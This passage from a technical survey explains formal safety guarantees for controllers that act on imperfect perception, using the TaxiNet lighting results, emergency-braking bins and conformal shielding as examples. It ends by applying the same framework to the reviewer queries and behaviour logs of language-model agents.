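The state space is continuous, so an algorithm cannot list the states. Instead, it works backwards through the network to find the regions of states that produce each label. For networks made of piecewise linear units, these regions are polyhedra. The algorithm then runs a version of HSVI, the heuristic search over beliefs, that assigns values to regions instead of individual states. It splits the regions where it needs more detail.

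In a car-parking problem, the network reports which cell of a grid the car is in. Yan and colleagues computed strategies that reach the parking spot, but these strategies maximise expected reward and do not guarantee safety. With a collision penalty of 1,000, equal to the reward for parking, the computed strategy could lead to a collision. With a penalty of 5,000, all the paths they plotted avoided the obstacle.

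The approach requires small networks and precise knowledge of their inputs. The network for the larger parking problem has one hidden layer of 15 neurons, and those in an aircraft collision-avoidance study have one hidden layer of 16. TaxiNet, by contrast, has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Applying the approach to it would also require an exact description of how the taxiway, light and weather produce each image. The approach also assumes exact transition probabilities, so its model is a continuous-state POMDP without an uncertainty set.

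### When conditions change

Lighting is a common reason errors persist. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet test images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the plane's heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones.

They then calculated the probability that the plane strays too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps each. The plane starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, and the table gives the worst case over all such starts.

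| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model redraws the lighting at every step, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images. It gives a risk of 0.307, which is about ten times the risk in constant bright light and just over half the risk in constant darkness.

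More data do not fix this problem and can make the certificate less safe. Suppose the obstacle robot's detector has q = 0.9 in bright light and 0.7 in the dark, and 18,500 test readings are split evenly between the two. The pooled interval is again [0.79, 0.81], with a guarantee of 0.934 for k = 2. But the robot succeeds with probability only 0.845 in the dark, and 0.916 on average if half of its runs are dark. The interval from the first 185 readings covered both conditions only because it was so wide.

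Engineers can avoid this by estimating a separate confusion matrix for each condition. If the condition is hidden but constant during a run, the result is a finite list of models, and methods for hidden-model POMDPs apply. If it changes between stretches in an unknown order, Watson and colleagues offer a simple bound. They look for a set of starting distributions with two properties under every condition: the probability of error in one stretch is at most ε, and a plane that avoids error ends the stretch with a distribution in the same set. Over m stretches, the probability of error is then at most

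1 − (1 − ε)^m

With ε = 0.05 and ten stretches, the bound is 0.40. It holds for every order of conditions, but the true risk may be much lower.

These guarantees do not cover conditions that are missing from the test data. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes a self-adaptive version of DeepDECS that synthesises controllers during operation. A designer can also calculate in advance how far a sensor may drift before a controller fails, as in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*.

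Both remedies work better if the robot can notice the change. The obstacle robot doesn't learn the correct answer during a run, but it can track how often two consecutive readings disagree. Independent readings disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which lies between 0.18 and 0.42 for q in [0.7, 0.9]. A higher rate over many runs suggests that the detector has become less reliable, and a much lower one may indicate repeated mistakes. However, the test can't distinguish a detector with q = 0.2 from one with q = 0.8, because their readings disagree equally often.

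### When the model's states are too coarse

A finite model puts many real situations into one state, and the detector's accuracy may vary among them. Cleaveland and colleagues address this in a study of automatic emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when its detector reports the obstacle. In the synthetic version of the study, the probability of detection at a distance of x metres is

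p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

Across a bin from 30 to 40 metres, this probability falls from 0.62 to 0.38. With enough data, a confidence interval shrinks towards the bin's average of about 0.5 and excludes most of the true values, so the model is wrong even though its estimate of the average is right.

To correct this, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve to all the data and measure how much the curve varies within each bin. They then widen the bin's confidence interval by that amount at both ends. In this example, the variation is about 0.245, so an interval that has shrunk to the single point 0.5 becomes roughly [0.25, 0.75]. Bins one metre wide would need widening by at most 0.025 at each end, but each bin would contain fewer readings, so its confidence interval would be wider to begin with.

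The experiment used a car that starts 50 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second. The calculated range contained the measured probability of avoiding a collision at every bin size with the widening, but only at very small bin sizes without it. Cleaveland and colleagues also tested the method with the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA driving simulator, and report that their models were conservative in practice.

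The proof assumes that the fitted curve varies within each bin at least as much as the true detection probability does. In the synthetic study this is almost guaranteed, because the true probability follows a logistic curve. A real detector might fail abruptly at one distance, for example where a reflection covers the obstacle, and a smooth curve could miss this.

### States that are missing from the model

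The obstacle robot's model assumes that one side of the corridor is always free. If an obstacle blocks the whole corridor, the detector still reports "left" or "right", and the robot collides whichever side it chooses. Even if none of 185 independent test scenes contained such an obstacle, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its probability would be about 1.6 per cent. Allowing for that probability lowers the guarantee for k = 2 from 0.845 to 0.831. Each of the two bounds can fail with probability 5 per cent, so the joint confidence falls to 90 per cent.

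The usual remedy is to add a state for "anything else", in which every pass fails, and to put an upper bound on its probability. The robot also needs a safe alternative, such as stopping, and a way to recognise unfamiliar images. The recogniser makes errors too, so the model needs intervals for their probabilities. For situations that nobody has thought of, even the upper bound depends on the test scenes being typical of real ones.

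*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction, so the perception system returns a set of possible states instead of a single guess. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability if the calibration data resemble the data in operation. The set makes uncertainty explicit, but it can leave the agent with few options. If coverage were set at 95 per cent for the obstacle robot and its detector were right 80 per cent of the time, the set would often include both possible sides for the obstacle, and passing on either side would be unsafe in one of the two cases. The set also cannot contain a state that the designer left out of the model.

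### Language-model agents

Some components of a language-model agent fit this framework. Suppose a coding agent queries a language model about whether a change to a program is faulty, and engineers find from labelled examples that the answer is correct with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, for both faulty and sound changes. The hidden state is whether the change is faulty, and each answer is an observation. An agent that repeats the query until it has received one answer two more times than the other has the same controller as the obstacle robot, and the same certificate of 0.845.

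The independence assumption is even less plausible here than for a camera. Every query gives the same code to the same model, so the model may miss a subtle fault every time. If the later answers always repeat the first, the guarantee is again 0.7. A different kind of evidence, such as running the program, is likely to help more than asking again.

Researchers are much further from building an uncertain POMDP of the whole agent. The model would need a finite list of hidden states that covers the relevant files, websites and user intentions, with valid probability bounds for every action. The agent's policy is also far larger than the controllers that existing methods can check. A language model's next action can depend on all the text in its context, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different contexts of 1,000 tokens. The controllers that researchers extract from recurrent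 networks often have fewer than ten memory nodes.

Engineers could instead group an agent's behaviour into a few visible stages, such as planning, editing and testing, and estimate from its logs how often it moves between them. The result would be a Markov chain with interval probabilities, which existing tools can check easily. But it would have no hidden states and no choice of controller, so it would not be an uncertain POMDP. It would summarise how one version of the agent behaved on past tasks. A new model version, an unusual request or a web page written to mislead the agent could move the true probabilities outside their intervals.

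Such a model can still be useful without a certificate. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe questioning a design's assumptions as a second role for formal methods. In the code-review example, even a rough model shows that the designer should measure how often the reviewer repeats its own mistakes before paying for more reviews.
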